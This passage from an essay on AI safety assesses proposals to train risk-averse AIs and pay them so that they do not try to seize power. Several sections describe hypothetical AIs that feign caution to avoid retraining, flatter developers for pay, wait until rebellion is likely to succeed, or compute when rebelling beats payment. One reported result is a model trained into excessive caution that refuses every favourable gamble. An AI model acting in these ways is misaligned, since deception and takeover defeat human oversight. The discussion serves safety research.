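- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything.

The second option gains about $679,000 on average and the first about $14,000. An agent with α = 0.01 should still choose the first, because it has the lower chance of ruin. Most people would probably choose the second, so a model is unlikely to learn this much risk aversion just by imitating human choices.

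### The same choice without a menu

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach caution as a character trait. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained models to answer as they would with such a description in the prompt. The training questions covered subjects such as personal finance and charity, and none was a choice between two gambles with stated probabilities.

They then compared these models with ones trained by Zhang and colleagues' methods, using new kinds of questions. Some required the model to act through a software tool or divide a budget freely. Others made the decision part of a longer task or replaced the numbers with words such as "likely". On average, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models acted as the target agent would 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on lotteries. On two Gemma models, lottery training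 did as well or better.

When there was no menu of options, the lottery-trained models often repeated the format of their training answers and put the whole budget on the gamble. This suggests that some of them had learned how to answer a type of question without becoming generally cautious. Character training could instead make a model too cautious. After this training, the larger Gemma model turned down the favourable gamble in every question designed to test for excessive caution.

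Character training also made all four models more likely to say they preferred immediate rewards. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying AIs later for work that humans can't judge straight away, such as AI safety research, and a preference for immediate rewards could undermine that plan. An AI that discounts at 10% a year would want about $630 in five years instead of $394 now, and one that discounts at 30% a year would want about $1,460.

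### Imaginary money and real opportunities

Even people's answers to imaginary gambles are uncertain evidence of their attitudes to risk, as Holt and Laury showed by comparing real and imaginary payoffs. A language model in these tests receives nothing whichever option it chooses, and may have no use for money. It can also answer correctly by applying a formula, much as a student can calculate the best bet for a cautious investor without being cautious.

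A real opportunity to seize power would also come without stated probabilities, and the AI might reach the decision through many small steps, none of them labelled as a gamble. The tests with software tools are closer to this, but their stakes are still imaginary.

Forethought recommends using real payments, partly because capable AIs will probably recognize fake ones. In its proposed Resource Lottery Training, an AI would choose between small gambles, the developers would run the chosen one, and the AI would spend its winnings as it liked, subject to safety checks. Its purchases could also reveal its goals.

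Small real payments would still not expose an AI that was only pretending to be cautious. Suppose it secretly values every galaxy equally and knows that developers will retrain it if it gambles. By turning down a favourable $100 bet, it loses a few dollars on average but keeps its chance at the universe. Larger payments would make it give up more money, but no company could offer enough to change its choice. Thornley and MacAskill accept that such an AI could pass the training. They hope to instil caution before an AI can deceive developers in this way, and argue that caution is simple to teach because developers can calculate the right answer to every gamble.

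### If the training works

Preferring $394 to the universe seems foolish, so an intelligent AI might reason its way out of that preference. Thornley and MacAskill reply that CARA preferences contain no inconsistency that others could exploit, and that neither the many-copies argument nor the prospect of repeated gambles would give the AI a reason to abandon them.

This rules out several reasons for changing, but an AI might have others. If it wants money only for making paperclips, and values each paperclip equally, it could decide that caution about money is a poor way to get them. Thornley and MacAskill think training would prevent this by changing the AI's underlying values. A rational, well-informed AI can't value each paperclip equally and also be risk-averse about money that buys paperclips at a constant price. Training must therefore change its values, its beliefs or its rationality,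 and they expect the values to change because false beliefs and irrationality would hurt its performance elsewhere. Their prediction is plausible but untested, and an AI that only pretends to be cautious would need none of these changes.

Critics also objected in online replies to the proposal that an AI paid for pleasing its developers may give them flattering advice instead of good advice. In response, Thornley suggests paying the AI a basic wage for following instructions and a bonus once people can judge the work. This would help only if the AI expects to receive the bonus and expects the judges to be competent.

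Another critic asked how such an AI would respond to threats. CARA utility has a ceiling but no floor once wealth can be negative. With α = 0.01, an AI with $0 would lose about 147 times as much utility by falling $500 into debt as it would gain by coming to own the universe. Similarly, if the AI cares about something that can get worse without limit, an enemy who threatened to make it worse could have more influence over the AI than any employer. Thornley replied that developers can observe an AI more closely than an enemy can, which makes their promises and penalties more credible. That reply is reasonable if developers can repair the damage, but weak otherwise.

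Some critics also worry that a cautious AI would wait until it was strong enough to win, while a bolder one might rebel early and fail, giving people a clear warning. Thornley replied that an early attempt might succeed, and that paid AIs could reveal their goals without that risk. The proposal includes the caveat that payment won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win, and it relies on weaker AIs to help make later ones safe.

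An AI's trust in humans strongly affects how powerful it must be before payment no longer deters it from rebelling. With α = 0.01, an AI certain to receive $800 has 99.97% of its maximum utility, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above that. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that humans will break their promise and leave it with nothing, a 95% chance of success is enough for it to rebel, and raising the salary makes almost no difference.
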